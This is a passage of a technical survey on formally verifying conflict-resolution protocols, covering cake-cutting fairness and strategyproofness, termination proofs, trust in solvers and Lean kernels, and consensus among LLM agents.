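# Formal verification of conflict-resolution protocols: termination, fairness and resistance to strategic manipulation

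## What is a conflict-resolution protocol, and what can be proved about one?

A conflict-resolution protocol is a set of rules by which agents with conflicting claims reach an outcome. The agents may be people, companies, vehicles or computer programs, and the outcome may be a division of property, a signed contract, a verdict or a right of way. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that such rules have a stated property, for example that every dispute ends or that nobody gains by lying.

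The study of fair division and the use of computers to check logical arguments developed separately. In the 1940s, the Polish mathematicians Steinhaus, Banach and Knaster made the sharing of a cake a mathematical problem (Endriss, 2010, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*). Programs that carry out logical deductions date from the 1950s. According to Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, computer scientists began to apply them to economic questions only in the decade or so before 2016.

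### A protocol as a game

To prove anything about a protocol, we first need a description of it that leaves nothing to judgment. Game theory provides one by describing the protocol as a game with a set of players and possible states. For each non-final state, the game specifies who moves and which moves the rules permit, and for each final state, it specifies the outcome. Each player also has a payoff for each outcome, a number representing how much the player values it. A run is one path from the start to a final state. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every state in which the player might have to act, including states the player never expects to reach.

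*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) describes a family of cake-cutting protocols in this form, as trees with two kinds of node. At one kind, an agent makes a cut within a given stretch of cake, and at the other, an agent picks from pieces already marked out. The next branch may depend on the order of the cuts and on earlier choices, but not on how the agents privately value the pieces.

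Cut-and-choose is the smallest useful member of the family. Its only rules are that Alice cuts the cake in two, Bob takes one piece, and Alice gets the other. The familiar advice is that Alice should make two pieces she values equally and Bob should take the one he prefers. Endriss prints this advice in brackets to separate it from the rules. It describes the honest strategy, which is the behaviour the protocol's designer intends. The rules allow Alice to cut pieces she values unequally, and no referee could enforce the honest strategy, because only Alice knows what she values.

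For example, the cake might be 10 cm long, with chocolate on the left 4 cm. Alice values chocolate and plain cake equally, so each centimetre is worth a tenth of the cake to her. Bob gives three points to each chocolate centimetre and one to each plain centimetre, for a total of 18. If Alice is honest, she cuts at 5 cm. The left piece is then worth 13 points to Bob and the right piece 5, so he takes the left, which is worth about 72% of the cake to him. Alice gets the right piece, which is worth half the cake to her.

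### Four claims about one cake

The first claim is termination, which means that every permitted run reaches an outcome. Here the proof is simple because the tree is two moves deep and has no loops. But if Bob is permitted to leave without choosing, the rules must provide for that, for example with a deadline and a default piece, or the protocol can get stuck. Proving termination for longer protocols requires a ranking function, a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

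The division is also fair in the sense of being envy-free, meaning that neither agent prefers the other's piece to its own. Suppose each agent values the whole cake at 1. Alice has cut it into two pieces she values at 1/2 each, so she doesn't envy Bob whichever piece he takes. Bob doesn't envy Alice because he has taken the piece he values at least as much as the other. With two agents and no cake left over, envy-freeness is equivalent to proportionality (each agent gets at least half by its own valuation), since each agent's values for the two pieces add up to 1. Endriss points out that the guarantee holds for each agent separately. An agent that follows the honest strategy gets at least half, whatever the other does.

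Envy-freeness does not guarantee that no part of the cake goes to two agents. If a faulty program gave the whole cake to both Alice and Bob, neither would envy the other. Bertram, Lai and Hsu (2024), in *Verifying Cake-Cutting, Faster*, call the missing property disjointness. They work with Slice, a programming language for cake-cutting protocols whose first version could verify envy-freeness but not disjointness. The proof for cut-and-choose is short, because a cut at point x makes the pieces [0, x] and [x, 1], which share only the point x, and a single point has no value. Disjointness is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens at any point of a run. A protocol that throws the cake away is both disjoint and envy-free, so if the whole cake must be handed out, the specification (the formal statement of what is to be proved) must include that requirement.

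The last claim is that no agent can gain by departing from the honest strategy. This holds for Bob, who gets whichever piece he chooses and would only be worse off choosing the one he likes less. But Alice can gain if she knows about the chocolate. She cuts at 3.1 cm, making the left piece worth 9.3 points to Bob and the right 8.7. He takes the left, and she keeps 6.9 cm, or 69% of the cake instead of 50%. The protocol still ends, gives no part of the cake to both agents, and leaves neither envying the other, but the last claim fails because Alice gained by departing from the honest strategy.

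Bob has dropped from 72% to just under 52%, and the closer Alice cuts to 3 cm, the closer he comes to exactly half. Brânzei and Phillips (2026) note in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* that, in general, a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes and cuts as well as possible leaves the chooser with exactly 1/2. Extra cuts can help the cutter do better. If Alice likes the ends of the cake and Bob likes the middle, she has to give up an end with one cut, but with two she can offer him the middle and keep both ends. In one of the paper's examples, a cutter who cares only about size secures 5/8 of the cake with two cuts.

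All of this depends on Alice knowing Bob's tastes. If Bob had cared only about size, as Alice does, her cut at 3.1 cm would have left her with 31%. When tastes are private, she can be sure of half only by cutting equally, so a single round of the protocol encourages her to cut honestly.

Repeating the division gradually weakens that protection. In *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024), the same two agents divide an identical cake over T rounds, and the chooser always takes the piece he prefers. The cutter uses binary search to find his halfway point. She cuts in the middle of the interval where it could lie, sees which side he takes, and discards the half that his choice rules out. About ten such rounds locate the point to within a thousandth of the cake, and from then on she exploits it. Her total loss, compared with knowing his tastes from the start,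 grows only as the logarithm of T. Taking the better piece is plainly right for the chooser in a single round, but over many rounds, a chooser who anticipates this strategy may sometimes do better to take the worse piece and mislead her. Brânzei and Phillips prove that, with two cuts, the more he is prepared to sacrifice, the larger the loss he can force on her.

### Dominant strategies and equilibria

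A dominant strategy is a best choice for an agent whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

In a single round, Bob has a dominant strategy but Alice does not, because her best cut depends on what he will choose. Cut-and-choose is therefore not strategyproof, which would require truthful reporting to be a best choice for every agent whatever the others report. It does have an equilibrium, in which Alice cuts at exactly 3 cm and Bob takes the left piece. Bob values both pieces at 9 points, so he cannot gain by switching. If Alice moved the cut to 2.9 cm, he would take the right piece and leave her with 29%.

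Brânzei and colleagues observe that this outcome is still envy-free, but the advantage is reversed, with the chooser now getting exactly half and the cutter getting more. Part of this result extends to any number of agents. If a protocol guarantees 1/n of the cake to each honest agent, no equilibrium can give anyone less, because an agent who got less could do better by switching to the honest strategy.

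Envy-freeness has no such guarantee. The Selfridge–Conway protocol, a classic method for three agents, produces no envy when all are honest, but the same researchers constructed an equilibrium in which the third agent departs from the honest strategy and ends up envying the first. By its own valuation, the third agent gets 13/28 of the cake, about 46%, compared with at most about 40% if it were honest, but the first agent gets 15/28. The claim that a protocol is envy-free is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which strategies the agents follow.

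Equilibrium is also a strong assumption. The analysis above supposes that agents know one another's preferences. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, add that a game often has several equilibria, so agents must coordinate on one, and that finding even one can be computationally hard. Designers prize dominant strategies because they spare agents these difficulties.

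### Three meanings of "fair"

So far, "fairness" has meant fair division, where the final outcome is measured against the agents' preferences. Writers on protocols also use the word for two other things.

An exchange is fair if both parties get what they were promised or neither does. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to sign a contract by email. Whoever signs first takes a risk, because the other can keep that signature and never sign. Fairness in this sense doesn't depend on the parties' preferences, so swapping a house for a pair of shoes is fair if both change hands, even if it is a bad bargain.

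Fair scheduling means that the rules keep no agent waiting forever. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) has a compact example with two traffic lights. Write g₁ for "the first light is green" and g₂ for "the second light is green". The requirement is

□(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ □◇g₁ ∧ □◇g₂

where □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ¬, ∨ and ∧ are "not", "or" and "and". The first part is a safety property: the two lights are never green together. The other two parts require each light to turn green again and again without end. A junction whose lights stay red for good meets the first part perfectly and fails the others. The formula puts no limit on the wait, however, so a light that turns green for one second a year still passes. A driver would want a stronger specification.

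### Proof and testing

A test of cut-and-choose checks the outcome for one cake, one pair of tastes and one cut. No number of tests can cover every case, because Alice can cut at infinitely many points and a taste is a function over the whole cake. The short proof above covers every case because it does not use the location of the cut. It uses only the facts that Alice values her two pieces equally and that Bob takes one he values at least as much as the other.

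A mathematical claim can hold in a long run of cases and still be false. Kerber and colleagues cite a conjecture of Euler's which implies that fewer than five fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. It stood for two centuries, until a computer found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Protocols pose a further problem because an opponent will look for the exceptional case. Suppose a programmer writes Bob's turn as "take the left piece if it is worth more; take the right piece if it is worth more" and forgets ties. Random tests will almost never produce a cut that splits the cake exactly evenly for Bob, so the program will seem to work. But an Alice who knows Bob's preferences will aim for that cut, and when she makes it the program hangs. No one can prove that the program terminates until it handles ties.

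### The tools and what one has to trust

Researchers can verify a protocol for two agents by hand. Larger protocols branch into so many cases that researchers use three kinds of program to verify them.

A model checker takes a finite model (a set of states and the permitted steps between them) and a property written in a logic of time, like the traffic-light formula. It goes through every reachable state, as *Model checking* (2019) describes, and returns either success or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. The counterexample is often the more useful result. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a driverless vehicle that had to obey "pause" and "run" commands from an emergency-stop system. The model checker Spin found a run in which a command arrived and the controller's state did not change as required. The software sampled commands only at the start of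 each cycle, so if a "run" came straight after a "pause", it missed the "pause" and the vehicle kept going. The engineers changed the software to queue the commands and handle them one by one.

One has to trust both the checker and the finite model's faithfulness to the real system. A cake can be cut in infinitely many ways, so someone must first reduce them to a finite number of cases. Three cases are enough for Bob's move: the left piece is worth more to him than the right, less, or the same.

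An SMT solver determines whether a logical formula with arithmetic is satisfiable, meaning that some values of its unknowns make it true. To prove a claim, one gives the solver the claim's opposite. Here the unknowns are a and b, the values Alice and Bob place on the left piece. To prove that both get at least half when a = 1/2 and Bob takes the piece he prefers, one asks the solver for values that meet those conditions but leave someone with less than half. It returns "unsatisfiable", so no such values exist and the claim holds. If one then removes the condition a = 1/2 and asks whether Alice can get more than half, the solver returns "satisfiable" along with values such as a = 0.31 and b = 0.52, which describe the crooked cut from before.

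Anyone can check those two numbers by hand, but the answer "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found defects in five solvers. Some of them wrongly answered "unsatisfiable", including z3, which the program verifier Verus relies on. He proposes accepting that answer only with a certificate, a list of small steps that a simpler program can follow.

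One of Philipp's examples has four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition makes y true and the second makes it false. If x is true, the third makes y true and the fourth makes it false. The four conditions therefore can't all hold. A certificate records each step of this reasoning and the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. Philipp also found defects in three existing certificate checkers, so he had AI agents write new ones and prove them correct. Users then have to trust a short list of components instead of a large solver.

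A proof assistant takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. It is the tool for claims that cover any number of agents or any preferences. Kerber and colleagues explain that no automatic procedure can settle every statement in a logic rich enough to express such claims freely, so someone usually has to supply the proof. Checking the proof, however, is automatic. Barthe and colleagues see this as a natural division of labour, in which the designer of a mechanism builds the proof and the participants run the checker without having to understand the proof.

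Trust in a machine-checked proof rests on the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks each step, and on the axioms the proof assumes. Both are open to question. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a leading proof assistant, fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a supposed proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that nanoda, a separately written checker, did not share the bug. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. For proofs from an untrusted source, including unreviewed work by AI, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running several independently written kernels.

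Checking a proof with more kernels cannot show whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, a proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that a protocol is envy-free even if the protocol gives the whole cake to Alice and also to Bob, because envy-freeness alone does not require their pieces to be disjoint.

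## How can one prove that a dispute always ends?

Suppose Alice is selling Bob a bicycle. They take turns, each either accepting the last offer or making a new one. These rules allow them to exchange offers forever, so the protocol does not terminate, even if both want a deal. A protocol terminates only if every run it permits ends.

A deadline guarantees that the dispute ends. Suppose the rules allow ten offers, and after the tenth the other agent must accept or walk away. Let r be the number of offers left. It starts at 10, falls by one with each offer, and cannot go below zero, so no run contains more than ten offers. This makes r a ranking function. The proof does not depend on prices or strategies, so it holds for any two agents.

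Showing that a quantity falls at every step proves that a dispute ends only if the quantity cannot keep falling forever. Suppose the rules set no deadline but require each new offer to narrow the gap between the asking price and the bid. A gap of £64 can shrink to £32, £16, £8 and so on without ever reaching zero, so the bargaining can go on forever. If prices must be whole pence, the bargaining must end, because a whole number can fall only so many times before it reaches zero.

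For the proof, we also have to assume that an agent whose turn it is eventually moves, which is similar to the fair-scheduling condition on the traffic lights. The count r falls only when somebody makes an offer, so it would stop falling if Bob stopped replying. A designer who doesn't want to rely on Bob replying can set a time limit, so that 24 hours of silence count as walking away. The proof then depends on the clock running and both agents accepting its reading, as with the time limits in blockchain disputes.

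Real procedures often have nested loops. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a knowledge base that several AI agents maintain. An agent can dispute an accepted entry, a review can restore it, and another agent can dispute it again. A retracted entry can also return as a new proposal. We can prove that this process ends by tracking three numbers in order: resubmissions left, disputes left and stages left. The number of stages left is not enough on its own, because each new dispute adds stages. We compare two such lists by the first number that differs, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Completing a stage lowers the third number. Opening a dispute raises the third but lowers the second. Resubmitting an entry may raise the second and third but lowers the first. Every move therefore produces a lower list, and a list of whole numbers ordered this way cannot keep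 decreasing forever.

The proof in *Deliberative Curation* instead adds up the longest possible path. With s resubmissions and d disputes allowed, its length is at most

(s + 1) × (t_review + d × (t_dispute + t_review) + t_max)

where the t's are time limits. If a review may take 3 days, a dispute 7 and the final allowance t_max is 7, then two resubmissions and three disputes give 3 × (3 + 3 × 10 + 7) = 120 days. Every stalled stage ends in retraction. The proof would work just as well with a different default, but under this one an agent that wants an entry gone has a reason to stall.

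### Finite, bounded and almost-sure termination

*Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) calls a protocol finite if it ends whatever the agents' preferences are, and bounded if the maximum number of steps depends only on the number of agents. Bargaining limited to ten offers is bounded. Bargaining in whole pence, where each offer must narrow the gap, is finite but not bounded, because an opening gap of a million pence leaves room for about a million offers.

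Randomness allows a weaker guarantee called almost-sure termination, which means that the protocol ends with probability one. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a fair coin after each offer and settle at the midpoint if it lands heads. An endless run of tails is possible, so the protocol is not finite. But the chance of k tails in a row is 1/2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the bargaining ends with probability one, after two tosses on average. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability at least p whatever happened before, the expected number of attempts is at most 1/p.

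### Dividing a cake by asking questions

Envy-free cake cutting clearly shows the difference between a finite protocol, which always ends, and a bounded one, which always ends within a fixed number of steps for a given number of agents. Two agents can use cut-and-choose, which takes two moves. For any number of agents, researchers did not find a finite protocol until 1995 or a bounded one until 2016.

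A protocol cannot observe an agent's preferences in full. The standard model, which Robertson and Webb set out in 1998, therefore allows only two kinds of query. An evaluation query returns an agent's value for a given interval. A cut query takes a starting point and a value, and returns an endpoint that makes the interval worth that value to the agent. If both agents value the whole cake at 1, cut-and-choose takes two queries. A cut query finds the point where the left piece is worth 1/2 to Alice, and an evaluation query returns Bob's value for that piece. The model counts queries but not computation. It assumes that answers are exact and truthful, and does not address whether an agent could gain by answering falsely.

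Dividing part of a cake without envy is easy. Giving everyone nothing is envy-free, and adding an envy-free division of some of the remaining cake keeps it envy-free, because values add up. The hard part is allocating the residue, the cake that nobody has yet received. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, point out that even if the residue keeps shrinking, some may remain after every finite number of steps. The same problem arises with the price gap that keeps halving.

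The way out is to give some agents an advantage so large that the residue no longer matters to them. Let Xᵢ be agent i's share so far, R the residue, and vᵢ agent i's value for a piece. Agent i dominates agent j if

vᵢ(Xᵢ) − vᵢ(Xⱼ) ≥ vᵢ(R).

The left side is the amount by which i prefers its own share to j's. If this amount covers the whole residue, i would not envy j even if j received all the remaining cake. Once everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can leave with what they have, and the group divides the residue among its members. Domination lasts because further envy-free sharing never reduces i's advantage and the residue only gets smaller.

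### One round of Aziz's protocol

Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, published in November, gives a protocol without randomness whose number of queries grows only as a power of n, the number of agents, times a logarithm. One of his examples has three agents, whom we can call Alice, Bob and Carol. Each spreads its value evenly within each third of the cake:

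| | Left third | Middle third | Right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Carol | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Alice, the cutter, divides the cake into three pieces she values equally, here the left, middle and right thirds. Bob and Carol both like the right third best, so the protocol trims it from the front until Bob values what is left exactly as much as the middle third. That leaves the last half of the right third, worth 2 to Bob and 2.5 to Carol. Alice takes the left third, Bob the middle and Carol the trimmed piece, and no one envies anyone else. The residue is the part trimmed off, worth 0.5 to Alice, 2 to Bob and 2.5 to Carol.

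The next step is to check for a group that everyone outside it dominates. Alice values her own share at 1 and Carol's at 0.5. The difference equals her value for the residue, so she dominates Carol. There is no domination between any other pair. Bob, for instance, prefers his share to Alice's by 1 but values the residue at 2. Carol cannot take the residue, because Bob does not dominate her and would envy her.

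The protocol therefore looks for an agent with an advantage over someone they do not yet dominate. Bob qualifies, with his advantage of 1 over Alice. In harder cases, agents must first pass this round's pieces around a circle, which can create a little envy.

A repair step removes any such envy and shrinks the residue. The protocol divides most of the residue into three large shares that every agent values almost equally, and keeps some thin slices as buffers. It places one large share behind each agent's bundle and two buffers in front, then trims from the front again, cutting only into the buffers so that the old bundles stay whole. In the example, the additions to any two bundles differ by at most 1/216 of an agent's value for the old residue, and the new residue is worth at most 1/72 of it. Bob valued the old residue at 2, so his advantage over Alice is still at least 1 − 1/108, while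 the new residue is worth at most 1/36 to him, so he now dominates her. By similar arithmetic, Carol dominates both Alice and Bob.

Since Bob and Carol both dominate Alice, she forms a group of one. After one more cutting step, she takes all the remaining cake and the protocol ends.

### Why counting dominated pairs proves termination

With n agents there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. The ranking function is the number of pairs (i, j) in which i does not yet dominate j. In the example, it is 5 after the first cutting step and at most 2 after repair.

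This proves termination only if each repair creates a new dominated pair, so Aziz chooses the sizes to guarantee that. Measured in a suitably small unit, the chosen advantage is worth at least 4n² − 1, repair uses up at most 2n of it, and the new residue is worth at most 2n². With three agents, at least 35 − 6 = 29 units of advantage remain, which exceeds the residue's maximum of 18.

Old pairs must also survive, which is less obvious because bundles can change hands during a round. Suppose Carol dominates Alice, and Alice's bundle then passes to Bob along with some cake from the residue. Carol values her own share at least as much as before, since her old bundle is now part of somebody's share and she envies nobody. Her advantage over the holder of Alice's old bundle can therefore drop by no more than her value for the added cake. The residue has lost that cake too, so her remaining advantage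 still covers the remaining residue. Carol now dominates Bob instead of Alice, so the count has not gone down.

At most n(n − 1) rounds can therefore need repair, which is 90 for ten agents. Aziz uses the slightly looser bound n² because he also counts each agent paired with itself. A round that does not reach repair ends with at least one agent leaving for good, which can happen at most n − 1 times.

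Trimming accounts for most of the queries, and a second ranking argument limits it. There are n! ways to assign n pieces to n agents, and it is not known in advance which assignment leads to the right trims. Aziz runs all the candidate assignments at once on a shared table of answers and takes the median of their estimates of what each agent will end up with. A test then either confirms the medians or finds an agent whose median is too low. If it finds one, the protocol can discard at least half the candidates, and it never discards a correct one. With ten agents there are 3,628,800 candidates at the start, so this can happen at most 21 times before only one remains.

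Each trim takes O(n⁵ log n) queries, or at most a constant multiple of n⁵ log n. With about n² rounds, the whole protocol takes O(n⁷ log n) queries. A variant that handles several cuts by the same cutter together needs only about n trims, so it takes O(n⁶ log n).

These bounds are far from practical. The constants in Aziz's procedure allow up to about 30 million queries for a single trim among ten agents. The direct implementation may also need a number of calculations that grows as n! times a power of n, and the query count does not include these calculations.

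### From a tower to a polynomial

Brams and Taylor's 1995 protocol always ends, but even with four agents, some preferences can make it run arbitrarily long. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) gave the first limit on length that depends only on the number of agents, n. The limit is a tower of six n's (n raised to the power n, raised to the power n, and so on). For four agents, the top three levels alone come to 4²⁵⁶, a number with 155 digits. Sokolov lowered the limit in 2023 by modifying and reanalysing the protocol.

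Most of the remaining progress came within three months in 2026. In September, Ye and Bai reached a single-exponential limit by discarding partial divisions that would have caused conflicts later, so that a polynomial number of partial divisions was enough. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) has a somewhat higher limit but a short, elementary proof. Aziz's rounds follow its sequence of trimming, reassignment and repair.

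In October, Mackenzie and Suzuki gave a randomized protocol with a polynomial expected number of queries. It makes tentative choices from random points of the cake, checks every promised inequality exactly, and discards the attempt if one fails. One kind of attempt succeeds with probability above 0.98. Another succeeds with probability at least 1/(64k) when k agents are still taking part, so it needs at most 64k tries on average. An unlucky run takes more queries, but the protocol never returns a division with envy. A second version stops after a set number of queries and reports failure with a small probability that the user chooses. In November, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) lowered the polynomial's exponent from 30 to 12 in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* and extended the result to chores, where agents want as little as possible. Aziz also reports a research note by Mackenzie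 and Suzuki, dated 12 November, with exponent 5.

| Protocol | Termination | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Brams and Taylor, 1995 | finite | no limit in terms of n |
| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | bounded | tower of six n's |
| Sokolov, 2023 | bounded | n^(8n²(1+o(1))) |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | bounded | n^O(1) · 2ⁿ |
| Psomas, October 2026 | bounded | 2^O(n log n) |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026 | almost sure | Õ(n³⁰) expected; Õ(n⁵) in the November note |
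| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026 | almost sure | O(n¹² log 2n) expected |
| Aziz, November 2026 | bounded | O(n⁷ log n); variant O(n⁶ log n) |
| Lower limit for every protocol | | order n² |

In the table, Õ ignores logarithmic factors and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows.

Procaccia proved the lower bound for deterministic protocols in 2009, and Farhadi and Hajiaghayi extended it to randomized protocols that succeed with any fixed probability. Their argument starts with agents who value all parts of the cake equally, so that a fair share has length 1/n. They then pick one agent at random and, within a stretch just longer than 1/n, move some of its value into a narrow bump. Unless that agent receives the bump, it envies whoever does. A query detects the change only if it goes to the altered agent, a chance of 1 in n, and has an endpoint in the altered stretch, a chance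 of about 2 in n. A protocol therefore needs on the order of n² queries to detect the change. The number of queries a deterministic protocol needs lies somewhere between n² and n⁶ log n, but nobody knows where.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Lean has checked the proofs of two of these results. Aziz's proof covers every n ≥ 2, all valuations in which single points have no value, and every valid reply to a cut query. The last condition matters because, if a stretch of cake is worthless to an agent, several cut points are equally correct and the protocol must work with any of them. Ties are easy to get wrong, and Ye and Bai's first version had a gap in its treatment of them, which they repaired with AI help. Aziz's Lean theorem covers the O(n⁷ log n) guarantee, and he proves the O(n⁶ log n) variant in an appendix.

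Farhadi and Hajiaghayi checked their four main theorems in Lean. The theorems cover a deterministic protocol for chores, randomized protocols for cake and chores, a lower bound of order n², and an impossibility result for mixed resources. For the randomized protocols, the formal statement includes termination with probability 1, exact envy-freeness of every division returned, and the expected number of queries, counting rejected attempts. It does not include every finer estimate in the paper. OpenAI's Codex helped substantially with the proofs and the Lean code. The code runs on a Lean release later than the one that fixed July's kernel bug. The theorems assume exact real numbers, so they do not cover rounding errors in a working program.

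### Limits on termination

Some cake-cutting problems have no finite protocol. If three or more agents must each receive a single unbroken interval, an envy-free division always exists, but Stromquist proved that no protocol can always find one with finitely many queries. A designer can instead accept a division in which no agent's envy exceeds a small tolerance ε. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) show in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that, for up to five agents, the number of queries needed grows only as a power of log(1/ε). For seven or more, their lower bound on the number of queries grows tenfold when ε becomes a thousand times smaller. The case of six agents is open. The paper also gives related hardness results for searches along a path on which some quantity rises at every step. Such a search must end, but the path can be exponentially long, so the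 rising quantity does not by itself guarantee that the search ends quickly.

A different problem arises when a resource mixes good and bad parts, such as an estate with a house that one heir wants and the others regard as a burden. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that, for three or more agents, no randomized protocol can both succeed with a fixed positive probability on every such resource and keep its expected number of queries below a single limit for all of them. This holds even if every agent values the whole at exactly 1, and even if the division only has to be approximately envy-free.

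The proof maintains a final stretch of the resource that every acceptable division must split. When a query to one agent comes too close to this stretch, the proof moves the start of the stretch past the points in the query and leaves that agent's valuation unchanged. For every other agent, it gives the part removed from the stretch negative value and adds enough positive value to the rest of the stretch to keep the total at 1. The answers the protocol has received stay the same, and they still don't determine where to cut. For a randomized protocol, the proof repeats this step until the protocol fails for almost all of its random choices.

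The theorem rules out a single limit on the number of steps that holds for all resources, but a protocol could still eventually end on each one. It relies on positive and negative values that can grow without limit while cancelling out, so it does not apply to resources on which those amounts have a common ceiling. It also does not apply to purely bad resources (chores), for which Aziz's O(n⁷ log n) bound also holds.

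Cake-cutting proofs also assume that every agent answers every query, which is unsafe on a network with no limit on message delay. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if even one agent may fail on such a network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others reach agreement. The others cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, it may already have acted on a different outcome. The proof constructs an endless run by starting in a state where two outcomes are still possible and showing that well-chosen delays can always lead to another such state, even though every message eventually arrives.

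The theorem does not apply to Alice and Bob's deadline because they share a clock. Network protocols usually make a weaker assumption, called partial synchrony, that after some unknown moment messages arrive within a fixed time. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems of autonomous agents, claims termination only under this assumption. The model's safety properties hold without it, since no agent commits an act without agreement. The model has no mechanism, such as an adaptive timeout or a source of randomness, for recovering from a period of unlimited delay, and it leaves open how to prove termination instead of assuming it.

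### Language models that keep revising their answers

Groups of language models can fail to agree even when every message arrives on time and no agent has a stake in the outcome. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 models under these conditions, asking them to settle on a number between 0 and 50. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. Of 600 runs without hostile agents, only 41.6% ended with all agents holding the same number and that number being one of their initial proposals. Most failures were timeouts. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention hostile agents, and in 59.1% when they warned that there might be some.

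Strictly speaking, all 600 runs terminated, because the round limit is a ranking function and "no consensus" counts as an outcome, but the limit could not ensure agreement. The experiment used two small models from one family, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

One reason for such failures is that the agents change their answers, whereas in classical agreement protocols a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models answer 17, 17 and 13, read one another's reasoning, and then answer 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a protocol that stopped a round earlier would have returned the wrong one. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers on a general-knowledge benchmark after seeing the reasoning of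 a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which changed one of its own.

In the Aegean protocol, a leader collects answers from a majority of the agents, circulates them for revision, and repeats. The termination proof assumes partial synchrony and a majority of agents that keep responding. Under those conditions, the leader has an answer it can return after two rounds of revision. Users can also require an answer to keep its support for several rounds in a row, which guards against short-lived majorities but weakens the argument for termination. The count of stable rounds restarts whenever the majority shifts, so it is not a ranking function, and a group that swings between two answers could continue forever. A round limit would prevent this.

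*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives an example in which two models assess whether a patient has sepsis and exchange reasons until they agree or run out of rounds. The paper's general theorem guarantees freedom from deadlock, meaning that every unfinished run can be continued to a finish. This is weaker than termination, since a loop whose exit is never taken is also free of deadlock. The limit on rounds comes from a counter in this particular program, and neither the theorem nor the counter guarantees that an individual call to a model will return.

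A "commit or abort" rule lets a dispute end whether or not the agents persuade each other. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which each agent submits one proposal per round, and the protocol applies a fixed rule to those that arrive. If enough agents give the same verdict for sufficiently similar reasons, the protocol commits to both the verdict and the reasons. If only the verdicts agree, it commits to the verdict alone. Otherwise it aborts and records why. A commit needs signatures from 2f + 1 agents, where f is the largest number of agents that may be hostile and the group has at least 3f + 1 members.

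The guarantee that a round ends in a commit or an abort depends on partial synchrony. The protocol also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that an honest agent signs only once per round, and that the program comparing the proposals gives identical output on every machine. Xu and colleagues found that the last assumption was false for their own software. Running it in a different environment changed its output by less than one part in a million, but even that can lead honest agents to sign different records. They recommend comparing the words of the proposals directly, which gives the same result on every machine.

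The protocol also aborts often. In tests with hostile agents, it committed on 72% of tasks when those agents submitted their proposals without seeing the others, and on 64% when they could read the others first. Users of such a protocol therefore need to specify what happens after an abort, for example that a person decides.

A commit can also produce the wrong verdict. Xu and colleagues describe eight honest agents judging a claim, of whom five find the evidence insufficient and three find that it supports the claim. Two hostile agents join the three, creating a five-five tie. The published tie-break favours "support", so the protocol ends on time with a fully signed verdict that most honest agents rejected. A four-line fix that requires a lead of at least one vote lowered the share of tasks with a commit by two percentage points when hostile agents could not see the other proposals, and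 did not lower it when they could.

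## How can one check that a division is fair?

A protocol can terminate and still divide unfairly, so its designer also needs a proof of fairness. That proof takes a few lines for cut-and-choose, but the Selfridge–Conway protocol for three agents, written as a program, already has 1,800 paths. In 2023, Bertram, Levinson and Hsu introduced the programming language Slice to automate the work. The user writes the protocol as a short program, and a translator turns it into a logical formula that holds when a run has finished and some agent envies another. An SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. If there are none, no run can end in envy.

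### Translating cut-and-choose

Let the cake be the interval [0, 1], and write V_A and V_B for Alice's and Bob's valuations. The six-line program has both agents follow the honest strategy, with Alice cutting at a point y. The translator treats each path through the program separately. Here there are two, depending on which piece Bob takes. If he takes the left one, the run satisfies

V_A[0, y] = ½ · V_A[0, 1] and V_B[0, y] ≥ V_B[y, 1].

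Alice now has [y, 1] and Bob has [0, y], so there is envy only if

V_A[y, 1] < V_A[0, y] or V_B[0, y] < V_B[y, 1].

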